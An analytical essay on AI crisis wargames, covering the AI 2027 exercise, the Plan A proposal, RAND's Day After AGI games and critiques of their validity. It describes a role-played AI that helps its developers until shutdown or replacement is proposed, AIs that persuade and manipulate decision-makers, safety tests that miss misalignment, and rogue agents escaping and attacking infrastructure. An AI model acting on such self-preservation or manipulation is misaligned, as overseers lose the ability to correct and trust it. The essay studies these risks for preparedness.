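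Adler (2025) subtitled his account in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, "My afternoon as a rogue artificial intelligence". His dice rolls went badly for the humans. His character was not evil, but if forced to choose, it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

This character is more useful than a villain, particularly for people whose idea of dangerous AI comes from films. An AI with these goals could sincerely help its developers for months, and a safety team looking for hostility would find none. The AI would have no reason to do anything alarming until someone proposed to switch it off or replace it, and the players might depend on it by then.

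During the game, Adler's character became steadily more capable, including at training still more powerful AI. Adler points out that it should soon have become much cleverer than he was, and that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's. Having a person play the AI is therefore better for revealing weaknesses in people's plans than for showing that a plan is safe. If that person can outwit the other players in an afternoon, this suggests that a more capable system could too, but a win for the other players doesn't show that they could beat a superintelligence.

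Another difficulty is that a safety researcher playing a misaligned AI will tend to do what safety researchers expect misaligned AIs to do. Adler found that the role gave him an interesting perspective on trying to succeed as such a system, but it is a human perspective, and a real system might hesitate, cooperate or blunder in ways that would never occur to him. He says in his title that the session changed his thinking, but this is one expert's report about himself.

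### A cautious Washington and a cautious Beijing

Another player, who also works on AI safety, has compared two variants of the exercise. Each changes one main assumption about who is worried about AI.

In the first variant, which resembles what the AI Futures Project calls Plan A, the American government is much more competent and much more worried about AI than the player expects it to be in reality. It leads an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. In the second, "Optimal China", the Chinese government is the worried and competent one. It considers both the risk of human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The AI companies, the safety community and Europe behave roughly as the players expect them to in reality, and the AI draws its goals at random.

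The humans won the first game easily because they achieved their pause, and the AIs won the second just as easily. The player's explanation is that the United States has more bargaining power because it has more computing power and more influence abroad. If it offers a pause and China refuses, the United States can return to a race that it will probably win, at some risk of losing control of the AI. China therefore has good reason to accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future.

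The argument fails when China makes the offer. An American government and a leading company that don't take the risk seriously believe they can win, so China has nothing to give them. In the game, China couldn't persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to support its proposal, because they were afraid to oppose Washington. Even if China were ahead on safety and spent everything it had on catching up in computing power, it could still be in a weak position.

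The start date affects the two games differently. "Optimal China" began about nine months before superintelligence, and China's best remedies are slow. It can't build a large number of chip factories in nine months, or assemble a coalition of countries that would each be taking a risk by joining. In the American variant the late start matters less, provided that the government acts at once, because a successful pause stops progress toward superintelligence. But the players don't have to persuade a reluctant President, win over Congress or overcome the companies' objections, which may be the hardest step. The result supports the claim that Washington might be able to get a deal if it were this cautious and this capable, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely such a deal is.

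Two games are too few to establish even the conditional claim, since a bolder Chinese player or different AI goals could have led to a different ending. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively in the second game and pressed for a deal earlier, and said he would like to see someone try again. The AI's goals came from a random draw, and in "Optimal China" they included a strong desire for power, limited by some ethical constraints.

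Some of the player's other observations don't depend on who won. In "Optimal China" the American companies' safety tests missed the AI's misalignment because they checked mainly for flagrant misconduct, which this AI would not have committed. The player knew of no really good tests for power-seeking or persuasion and wasn't sure what to do about it. That gap is worth investigating even if the game was unrealistic.

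The AIs also gained much of their influence through persuasion, well before they were superhuman at it. Past a certain point, everyone who mattered needed an AI adviser to keep up, and the AIs exploited any disagreement between humans. Even an AI that followed its written instructions could become dangerous, because people under its influence would rewrite the instructions to suit its values. The player doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these games. A human playing an AI tells the facilitator that it persuades someone, and the facilitator decides whether it works, so a generous facilitator could easily make the AIs unrealistically persuasive.

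The session also made Taiwan even more important, which was a surprise. Missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power, so a month of Taiwan's chip production was now larger relative to what remained. The designers hope that play will uncover effects like this, which someone reading a chart of chip supply might miss.

Adler and the second player already knew what misalignment was and why a company might race, so neither represents a low-context audience. The second player noticed that safety tests were checking for the wrong thing by drawing on knowledge of real tests that a diplomat or a history professor wouldn't have. A newcomer might learn more from the same exercise, or might spend most of it trying to understand basic terms such as model weights.

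### The game's clock and the real one

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo (2026) drew on his group's grading of its own predictions and judged that events were close to being on track with the forecast behind the exercise. He wrote that if events continued at roughly 65% of the scenario's speed, an "automated coder" would arrive in 2028. He defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

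AI 2027 appeared in April 2025 and placed the arrival of a superhuman coder about 24 months later. At 65% of that speed, it would take about 37 months, until May 2028. The Montréal community's version of the exercise has already moved its start from April 2027 to January 2028.

The forecasters' expectations moved in both directions. By early 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had slipped to late 2029, but in April he brought it forward to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The changes were partly due to new data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Kokotajlo now estimated that this length was doubling every four months rather than every five and a half. He also made a personal judgement about how capable an automated coder would need to be. He had thought it would need to complete, four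 times in five, tasks that take a person three years, but he reduced this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

AI progress has run at two-thirds of the speed forecast, which is fairly good for a forecast of very fast progress. Anyone who dismissed the exercise as fantasy in 2025 should take this into account. But the grading covers progress toward the automated coder, and the exercise begins when that coder already exists. Grading 2025 and early 2026 therefore can't test the exercise's most important assumption, which is that superintelligence follows about nine months later because AI will by then be doing the research.

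The group's later work suggests slower progress. AI 2040 has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if nobody takes decisive action. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the automated coder is mid-2028, which would leave at least 18 months between the two, about twice as long as in the game. The comparison is rough, because Kokotajlo's date is the middle of a wide range and the 2030 date belongs to a story. Still, doubling the time would matter a great deal to a player in China's position, since China lost the game partly for lack of time.

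### From the Plan A game to a proposal for 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the plan, the American and Chinese governments act together and delay superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* reports that the group wants a "verified slowdown", and quotes Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's six authors, as wanting development to take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

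The document and the game variant share their main premise. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the document, explains that the story starts from a world like that of AI 2027 but makes America wise "by narrative fiat". Other countries behave naturally and try to thwart America when they have reason to. China agrees to the deal because it shares some of America's fears and, since it is losing the race, would benefit from an enforced tie. This is very close to the second player's explanation of why the humans won.

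The game shouldn't count as separate evidence for the plan, because the same group produced both, and both assume a wise American government. But it can test the plan's account of China, since it lets a player who is trying to win as China look for reasons to refuse. If several determined players couldn't find one, that account would look stronger.

Plan A also differs from the pause in the game, which was to last as long as possible. Semafor describes the proposal as a temporary pause of frontier research. In Astral Codex Ten's fuller summary, the two countries let AI improve under joint supervision and halt its progress in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the best human experts. They then use those AIs to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Plan A doesn't call for an indefinite halt because its authors expect any such treaty to break down eventually.

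Much of the plan concerns how each side could check on the other. The two governments would control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that both could inspect. The plan estimates that the governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to become decisive. In a game, the facilitator has to settle all this in a minute or two. One commenter on the announcement raised a problem that Reality would find difficult, arguing that controls on large data centres would fail if researchers discovered a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that the plan includes serious efforts to slow that kind of discovery too.

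Timing is also a problem. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to prepare, and the exercise begins about nine months before superintelligence. If Washington and Beijing reached an agreement in the first round, each would have to stop work before it had the equipment to verify that the other had stopped. They could send inspectors and count chips, but for the first year each government would be relying on checks it knew were incomplete. Players who secure a pause in half an hour can easily miss this, and a facilitator who wanted to test Plan A seriously could make them play through that year.

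## RAND's Day After AGI games and the case for rehearsing government decisions

RAND's Day After AGI games ask players to accept, for two hours, only that one particular crisis has happened, and then to work out what the government would need to know, what it has the power to do and whether anybody has written a plan. Girven, whose team runs the games, describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". An official who thinks superintelligence by 2028 is nonsense could still take part, but has little reason to spend six hours in the AI 2027 exercise, because its pace comes from a forecast that the official rejects.

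### Planning for a crisis that may never come

Nobody has built AGI, and experts disagree about how to define it, so it is hard to write a law or a budget for it now. Planning for particular emergencies is easier. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, RAND's Jim Mitre (2025) argued that the government should have plans ready for contingencies such as a loss of control or a technological surprise that puts China ahead.

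Rehearsing these decisions makes sense even if both events are unlikely. A city might put the chance of its dam failing at one in a thousand and still want the phone number of the person who can open the sluices. Finding the number in advance takes almost no effort, and looking for it during a flood would delay the response.

The argument is strongest for preparations that are cheap or would help in many different crises. Better defences around water and power stations would help against criminals and hostile states as well as rogue AI. The argument is weaker for a weapon that only works against a rogue AI. Before spending billions on one, a government would want to know how likely a rogue AI is, so it would need the forecast that RAND had set aside. Players can ignore this difficulty because they can request a new capability without paying for it.

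Someone also has to choose which crises to rehearse. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) say they emphasised loss of control because people often describe the potential harm as very large, even though it is unclear how it would come about. Their funders include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have both funded much work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. Still, a department that played only these scenarios would rehearse the dangers that most worry RAND's researchers, which may not be the ones it is most likely to face.

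### The Day After method

RAND researchers devised the Day After method in the 1990s for exercises about nuclear weapons. Players start after something has already gone wrong. Smith and colleagues drew on the method for their AI exercises and cite a chapter about it in a 2003 RAND book. RAND included an AI crisis exercise in a December 2024 retreat for senior national-security officials and technology executives at Sunnylands, an estate in California. By April 2025 it was running its current series, Infinite Potential.

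In many of these sessions, the players act as the President's national-security committee, formally the Principals Committee of the National Security Council.

1. An expert briefs the committee on the crisis, using fictional intelligence and public reports, and players ask questions.
2. The National Security Advisor, played by the facilitator, leads a discussion of what the crisis means for the country. The committee debates courses of action that its staff has prepared and recommends one to the President.
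3. The expert returns with news, usually bad, and the committee debates again.
4. Players look back at their earlier advice. Some groups also "backcast", which means asking what someone could have done before the crisis to prevent it or soften it.

Playing a member of the Principals Committee requires much less technical knowledge than running OpenBrain, the fictional company in AI 2027. The head of an AI company has to decide whether a strange test result justifies delaying a model, and a player who doesn't know what such tests can detect can only guess. Real members of the Principals Committee are rarely engineers, so it is both sensible and realistic for the player acting as Treasury Secretary to ask how anyone knows that an attack came from China. A diplomat or an economist can therefore play well from the start.

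RAND's staff still make technical judgements when they write the briefing and the list of options beforehand. A player who sees three courses of action may not think of a fourth, and may not realise that one of the three is technically impossible. Because nobody rules on the committee's advice, a confident group can leave with a bad plan without learning that it was bad.

Notetakers then record the issues that most shaped the discussion, the capabilities that players wanted, and the "playbooks" (written plans for a particular kind of crisis) that players thought someone should prepare. They also record needs that the discussion only implied. So when RAND reports that participants wanted something, this may be a notetaker's reasonable interpretation rather than a request that a player made.

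### Two Moonshots: when a company claims to have AGI

In the first scenario RAND reported on, American intelligence learns that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on achieving AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that its system has passed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks for direct government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs. Girven writes that even experienced policymakers struggled with them.

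Players first struggled to decide whether to believe what they heard. China's 12-month schedule implied a claim about what its engineers could do, and the company made its claim openly while asking for help. Both China and the company had reasons to exaggerate. Players wanted the government to be able to judge such claims for itself and to have an established way to work with AI companies.

Players also discussed what was holding the companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they looked for ways to give companies access to sensitive or even classified data. These are familiar tools of industrial policy, and a player can discuss them well without knowing how to train a model.

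The groups disagreed about the consequences of coming second. Some players thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. They favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal processes, and gave more serious thought to options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues describe both positions in their summary but don't say how many players held each, so we can't tell from the runs which way officials lean.

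Players disagreed partly because they meant different things by AGI. Their definitions affected how much time they thought the government had, and so what they advised it to do. Players can miss this difference when they are arguing about something else, such as China.

The scenario also steers players towards deciding how much to help an American company, because China is racing and the company is asking for help. RAND's summary of the crisis mentions no accident or misbehaving AI. If the briefing didn't either, the players who argued for an agreement with China raised safety unprompted. That would be more impressive than similar concern in a scenario about a rogue AI, although those players may have already been concerned before the game.

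### Robot Insurgency: an attack with no known attacker

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the scenario, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks.

Fifty people took part. Thirty-three were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, and 17 were current or former government officials, including former deputy secretaries. The officials were spread unevenly across the four groups. One group had 11 officials and no analysts, while another had one current or former government staff member and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. When Smith and colleagues write that all four groups agreed on something, they give these two groups equal weight.

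Few of the players were new to AI. RAND chose analysts who were familiar with the subject. For officials, it started with those whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added officials from agencies that AGI might affect, people who had shown an interest in AI, and others whom invitees or RAND's experts recommended. Officials who had thought little about AI could still be invited, but they were less likely to be.

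All four groups spent much of the first turn on the question of who was behind the attack, because each possible answer called for a different response, and the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move forces to deter further Chinese action, perhaps around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI was acting alone, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks.

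Players therefore wanted a faster way to trace AI attacks to their source. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised and planning how to disable dangerous robots. Uncertainty about further attacks made them more willing to choose aggressive measures, even disruptive ones.

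Every group wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but doubted that the government could do it. Players didn't know which systems were most at risk, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical infrastructure sectors to decide what to protect. Private companies own most of the machines they were worried about, and some of the machines come from abroad, so a shutdown would need the cooperation of many firms. Some players wanted manufacturers to build physical switches into the machines, in case an attacker had taken over the software. The two groups that considered this in a backcast also raised concerns about security and civil rights.

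In the second turn, when the players learned that AI agents were responsible, all four groups wanted to attack the agents but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. All four also wanted a private channel to Beijing, preferably one the two governments had set up before the crisis.

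One group noticed that an AI that had spread through the world's digital systems would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks too, so the government couldn't rely on them to coordinate with companies or allies. The other three groups made plans that depended on large-scale coordination, and Smith and colleagues don't report that they raised this problem. This is a good argument for repeating an exercise with different people, and a reason not to judge an idea by how many groups came up with it.

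Players disagreed most clearly about what civilians should do, which two groups discussed. Some thought the threat might justify asking people to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others replied that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. Neither group settled the question, but both agreed that the government would need a plan for talking to the public.

Smith and colleagues call their results an initial view. They made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs, and they are waiting for many more runs before judging which policies are best. They may also give future groups some of the capabilities these players asked for, such as a quick way to identify the attacker. If players who had that information still couldn't agree on a response, or chose one their briefers thought hopeless, identifying the attacker would look less important than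 these four groups believed.

### Business and Civil Society: players outside government

The government owns very little of the world's advanced AI, and in April 2026 RAND reported on a scenario in which people outside government make the decisions. Players took the roles of business and civil-society leaders, according to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026), a page on the public discussion site Society Speaks. The crisis concerns the economic and social disruption that very capable AI could cause, and RAND also lists it among the scenarios in which people might lose control of the technology.

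RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* combines findings from this scenario and a related one, Economic Crisis. It covers 26 games across the two scenarios, played between April 2025 and May 2026. The players included former officials and people who work in business, civil society, think tanks and AI policy, and some came from Europe and Asia.

Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could eliminate whole categories of work faster than retraining schemes or unemployment systems could respond. They also worried that if companies produced more with fewer employees, income tax revenue would fall just as more people needed support. In many games, players feared that a few AI companies would become powerful enough to resist regulation and influence politics. Players don't need to understand AI to have these concerns, because towns have lost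 their main employers before and governments have had to deal with monopolies.

Competition with China was a harder problem, and players found no easy answer to it. Adopting AI more quickly might worsen unemployment and unrest at home, but slowing down could mean falling behind economically and militarily. RAND's recommendations include emergency funds that Congress would approve in advance and the government would release when job losses passed a certain level. They also include trials of shorter working weeks, a universal basic income and national service, so that governments have some evidence about them before a crisis.

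These results are better evidence of what players feared than of how business leaders would behave. RAND summarises the two scenarios together, so a reader can't tell whether a union leader and a former Treasury official wanted different things. RAND also used an internal AI tool to combine the notes, then checked the result for accuracy and completeness. That is a reasonable way to handle 26 sets of notes, but a summary of common themes can easily omit a well-argued objection that only one person raised.

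The same games can appear in more than one RAND report. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* also draws on 26 games, including games of Business and Civil Society, so adding the two totals would probably count some sessions twice.

*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) offers more specific advice for businesses. It suggests that large customers, investors and insurers should reward AI companies for managing risks well, and that smaller firms should name an executive responsible for AI and keep a list of where they use it. Most of this needs no new law. The advice is based on a literature review and interviews as well as five RAND exercises, so it is hard to know how much the exercises contributed.

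### Making an unfamiliar danger familiar

RAND's reports describe what players wanted in each scenario. Together, they suggest that players usually treated AI as a problem their institutions already knew how to discuss, though RAND doesn't make this claim itself. Players treated it as a contest with China in Two Moonshots, a question of who had attacked in Robot Insurgency, and a matter of jobs and taxes in the economic games.

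Other RAND scenarios fit the pattern. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players facing a pandemic from an AI-designed virus gave top priority to better biological surveillance and early warning, which health officials would want for any new disease. The players also debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them, which is closer to what is new about the problem.

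In Cyber Surprise, China has an AI that repairs its software so quickly that American intelligence agencies start losing their access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit the United States and Taiwan, and the evidence points to Beijing but doesn't prove it was responsible. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions in which many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access before it disappeared, and some suggested stealing the model. The attacks might have come from an AI that its Chinese operators no longer controlled, in which case Beijing could have seen sabotage as an attack during an emergency.

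The scenarios encouraged some of this, since the briefings for Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise include China. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, a Chinese influence campaign exploits Americans' anger about AI and jobs, then escalates to attacks on AI infrastructure. Players concluded that the campaign succeeded because people already distrusted the government and AI companies. Public distrust of AI is then a weakness an enemy can exploit, but some of the distrust might be justified. RAND's recommendations partly allow for this by calling for credible safety commitments from the companies.

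Robot Insurgency is a better test because the second turn removes the human enemy. All four groups now wanted to work with China, but much of their thinking remained military. They asked for rules of engagement, a means of counterattack and ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis.

A familiar approach can be reasonable. In *Thoughts*, a player in an AI security exercise run by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) doubts that AI incidents are so different from ordinary cyber incidents. He regards AI as a technique that many fields will use, and his first impression was that those fields could adapt their existing procedures. The CISA exercise wasn't about AGI, and he may well be right about the AI that most organisations use. Existing procedures are less useful in the crisis in Robot Insurgency. Identifying an attacker helps when there is somebody to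 threaten, punish or bargain with, but the company that built a rogue AI might be easy to identify and still be unable to stop it.

With enough effort, a government could answer some of the questions that players had for experts, such as which machines are vulnerable, where an AI agent came from, or how the best American models compare with a Chinese one. Players also had questions that nobody can currently answer. Those in Two Moonshots wanted to know whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage, and those in Robot Insurgency wanted to understand the motives and psychology of an AI that wouldn't communicate with them. An expert who answered either question confidently would have been guessing, and players with little technical background might not have been able to tell.

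Smith and colleagues list seven key issues, along with the capabilities and playbooks that players wanted. None of these concerns how a company trained or tested the agents before they escaped, or whether other companies should stop building similar ones. In every group, some players wanted to develop AI for cyberdefence quickly, but the published account records no discussion of how the government would know that it could trust this AI. These omissions may have more to do with the players' roles than with their opinions, since a committee that meets in the week of an attack will naturally talk about stopping it, and the players had only two hours.

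Many players thought an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible once they had spread so widely. Smith and colleagues report that players therefore stressed the need to build capabilities and resilience beforehand. This worry also seems to be a reason to discuss how to prevent such agents from escaping, and a longer backcast would give players time for that.

### What governments have tried

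Canada's government took part in a session that gave more attention to prevention. On 26 March 2025, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and Cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, brought about 30 people to Ottawa for a day. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. Cass-Beggs and da Mota (2026), in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe the five versions of 2030 that the participants considered:

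- AI has barely improved, though people can control it better.
- AI is much more capable but falls short of AGI, and society depends on it in ways that make it vulnerable.
- Two or more groups have superintelligences that they can control.
- One group has the only superintelligence, and can control it.
- Nobody can control the superintelligence.

Comparing several futures makes it easier to choose a crisis, since a sceptic and an enthusiast can each find one plausible. The participants' recommendations also went further than those of RAND's players, and included preventing anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process had judged the risk tolerable. A group looking five years ahead has time to propose an international agreement, which a committee responding to a cyberattack does not.

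The format may not be the only reason for the difference. The think tank's organisers work on international AI governance and gave participants a background paper in advance. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also note that their report doesn't necessarily reflect every participant's views. A stricter comparison would be to run both formats with the same officials and see whether their advice changed.

Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France have also practised, in exercises that resembled RAND's because the officials played members of a Cabinet. RAND held 17 games in Europe or with European scenarios between October 2025 and February 2026, according to its *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games*. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations so far, for audiences that include policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners.

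More sessions will help only if the players' requests are specific enough to act on. The player in the CISA exercise complained that "information sharing" was too broad to solve. He wanted to know what information each organisation lacked, and why the organisation that had it might consider it too risky to share. The same complaint applies to RAND's players, who often asked for closer partnerships with AI companies. A company whose model may have killed 26 people may not want to hand over its records that week, because it has to consider its lawyers, competitors and shareholders.

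Members of the US House of Representatives played American officials and advisers in a July 2026 game, so they practised the executive branch's job rather than their own. Some of the powers that RAND's players wanted, such as requiring manufacturers to build shutdown switches into robots, would probably need a new law. Members of Congress could rehearse writing one by trying to agree on the text of an emergency bill before the second turn.

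## The case that players' choices reflect the game more than the world

All four groups in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a private channel to Beijing. A sceptic would point out that RAND had written the attack, invited the players, seated them as the President's advisers and told them in the second turn that the enemy was an AI. Real officials might want the same channel in a real crisis, or almost anyone might ask for it when given that role and briefing. This is a question of external validity, or how well behaviour in a game indicates behaviour outside it.

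The political scientists Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, recommend games for studying events that are rare or hard to observe, a category that includes AGI. They argue that games absorb people more than questionnaires do, that senior players resemble real decision-makers more than ordinary survey respondents do, that players deal with one another much as officials would, and that they face the consequences of their choices. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, accepts that a game may be more realistic than a survey but doubts that it is realistic enough to support claims about the real world.

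Most AI exercises have only some of these advantages. RAND recruits former deputy secretaries, but they have no live opponent and their decisions don't change the second turn. In Intelligence Rising, players face opponents and their decisions have consequences, but most players worked on AI or were training to, and probably few had served in a cabinet.

### Who decides what happens

Robert Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, describes in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006) a large naval game from 2000 in which commanders had to act very quickly to avoid catastrophic casualties. They needed permission from the national leadership, played by a small group of experts whom the game's directors pressed to decide fast and aggressively. The commanders struck first and won overwhelmingly, and the organisers concluded that fast, networked command was a very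 good thing. Rubel thinks this conclusion was worthless, because no real government would have decided that way.

The AI 2027 exercise is open to the same criticism in reverse. Superintelligence arrives within a few turns, and players come away thinking that governments are too slow. That may well be true, but almost any government would look slow on that timeline.

Rulings give the organisers a second way to influence the result. Rubel writes that umpires in free play sometimes decide where the story must be by a certain point, then work out what must have happened to get it there. He thinks freely judged games can reveal connections or expose defects in a plan, but can't show "who would win". Tecott adds that the people making the rulings are often in a hurry, work out of the players' sight and have their own teaching aims.

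Fixed rules solve this only if they model reality well. A navy can compare its combat tables with real battles, but nobody has a record of how often a newly built AGI turns out to be safe. The odds in Intelligence Rising are therefore based on the designers' opinions, even though players can see the dice roll.

Designers can fairly reply that somebody has to make these choices. *Wargames as Data* (2023) describes a "trilemma" in which a designer who wants results that are easy to analyse gives up some realism and some of the players' engagement. Its example is the International Crisis War Game, a three-hour game about cyberattacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. The researchers invented the countries because players tend to caricature real ones. They also scripted the adversary so that every team would face the same behaviour.

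Designers can also say that free play exposes their assumptions. *Shall We Play a Game?*, a review of 100 works on AI in wargames by Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, argues that games which leave both players and umpires free are better at exploring uncertainty and revealing what people take for granted, while fixed rules tend to oversimplify. A player can at least object to a ruling they find absurd, which is harder to do with a written forecast.

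This answers the concern about rulings well but handles the pace of AI progress poorly, because a player who disputes the pace still has to play at it. Running the same exercise at two speeds and seeing which conclusions held at both would be more convincing. The two variants of the AI 2027 exercise changed which government was worried about AI, but not how fast AI improved.

### Moves that nobody thinks of

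Thomas Schelling, an economist who took part in crisis games for the US government in the early 1960s, wrote that nobody can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". This limit seems fatal to games about AGI, because if nobody alive would think of the important moves of the 2030s, no player will make them.

Schelling was defending games when he wrote that a person cannot draw up a list of things that would never occur to him, as the passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020) shows. Games also motivate people and let them try out policies they wouldn't want to propose seriously, but he thought analysis could in principle produce the same insights without those benefits. However, an analyst working alone has no second person to think of things the analyst never would.

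Both readings are correct. A game adds only the imagination of the other people in the room. In Robot Insurgency, one of the four groups realised that the rogue AI had probably compromised the phone network, so a fifth group might have noticed something the other four missed. But even a hundred groups of officials might miss something a very capable AI would notice.

The difficulty is greatest for whoever plays the AI. Tecott considers it hard to represent even a human adversary's thinking, and Adler, who played the AI, thought his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's. Designers can reply that a real superintelligence could do at least as much as the human playing it.

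That works for the AI's ability but not for its motives. Whoever writes its possible goals will probably choose ones that make sense to humans, such as survival or power. The defences players invent against those goals might be useless against a system with much stranger ones.

### Nothing at stake, and the same people in the room

Rubel reports that players tend to be more aggressive than they would be with real lives at risk. Nobody dies in a game, and no subordinate warns that an order will get people killed. Players also don't have to plan for what happens after the last move. In Cold War games, the American side often lost groups of amphibious ships because players had left them in exposed positions.

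Players don't have to live with what happens after the game ends, which weakens the most reliable finding from Intelligence Rising, that no team with radically transformative AI held it back for safety reasons. From Rubel's account, we would expect players to be reckless in a final round whatever the technology was.

Schelling, by contrast, saw players usually avoid escalation. In an interview with WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, he recalled games in which military and civilian officials played the American and Soviet sides of a crisis, often over Berlin. The organisers fed both teams false information to provoke them into drastic action, but this rarely worked, and the teams seldom came close to using nuclear weapons. He thought that people who reach high office are cautious even in a game, and that they expected the Soviets to be cautious too.

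Exposing ships is a different kind of risk from starting a nuclear war, so both men may be right. But their views together mean that we can't correct a game's results simply by assuming that players are always too bold and real governments would be somewhat more careful.

Designers might reply that a rehearsal doesn't need real fear. A fire drill can reveal that someone has locked the back stairs, even though nobody believes the building is burning. This is a good defence of RAND's lists of missing plans, but a weaker one of any claim about whether a President would hesitate, because fear is part of what causes hesitation.

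The guest list is another source of bias. Rubel describes a large military organisation that built a system to combine the results of many wargames, giving more weight to findings that recurred. The system mostly recorded the comments of senior experts. Organisers invited the same experts to game after game, and an expert with a favourite idea would raise it each time, so the system counted one person's opinion as several findings.

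Two-thirds of the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency were analysts from RAND and similar organisations, so if they all wanted a channel to Beijing, they may have wanted one before they arrived. Sepinsky (2021) warns in *Is It a Wargame?* that when a sponsor doesn't understand what wargaming is for, even a great game often just repeats what players already know. Rubel adds that once an organisation has invested heavily in a game, few people have much reason to criticise it.

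The best reply is that shared opinions matter if the players are the people who would make the real decisions. If every member of a cabinet believes that China will cheat, that belief will affect what the cabinet does, whether or not it is true, so revealing it in a game is a real finding. This reply doesn't support games played by students or analysts, who would not make those decisions.

### Does the game create the race?

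Some critics object to AI exercises in particular. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that talking about an AI race is dangerous even if no race is under way. People who believe they are in a race have a reason to cut corners on safety and distrust the other side's proposals, and this behaviour can start the race they feared.

An exercise may present AI policy as rivalry more effectively than a speech. Organizers seat one group at a table marked "United States" and another at a table marked "China", give each a score or a secret, and start a clock. Someone who has never thought about AI policy could reasonably conclude that it is simply rivalry. The rules of Intelligence Rising don't allow the two sides to win together.

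A larger experiment, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), shows how much the description of a rival can matter. The researchers had 214 national security experts play in 48 teams, each advising the American President during a crisis near Taiwan in which the US Navy had a new AI-enabled weapon. They randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's level of training. In the second move, after the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, they told some teams that China was trying to escalate and others that it wanted to maintain the status quo.

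China's attitude changed what the teams recommended. The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect, though with 48 teams the researchers could have missed a small one. The players were sensible to respond differently to a hostile China, but this means that someone who writes "China is racing" into a scenario partly determines the advice it produces.

Designers can reply that the rivalry is real. The United States and China compete over AI, and an exercise that left this out would also leave out the main obstacle to any agreement. Players can also resist the framing. In RAND's Two Moonshots, the briefing was about Chinese spending, yet some players were prepared to give up part of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing.

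Both points are fair, but neither tells us how many players would favour cooperation under a different briefing. A designer could easily test this by giving half the groups a scenario in which China has just proposed joint safety tests. The designers of Intelligence Rising could also add a way for players to win together and see whether treaties became more common.

### Starting from a false premise

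Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raise a more basic objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will change society profoundly but over decades, as electricity did. After a method is invented, somebody has to turn it into a product, and then hospitals, banks and ministries have to reorganise their work around it, which they do slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from the power it has, which depends largely on what people allow it to control.

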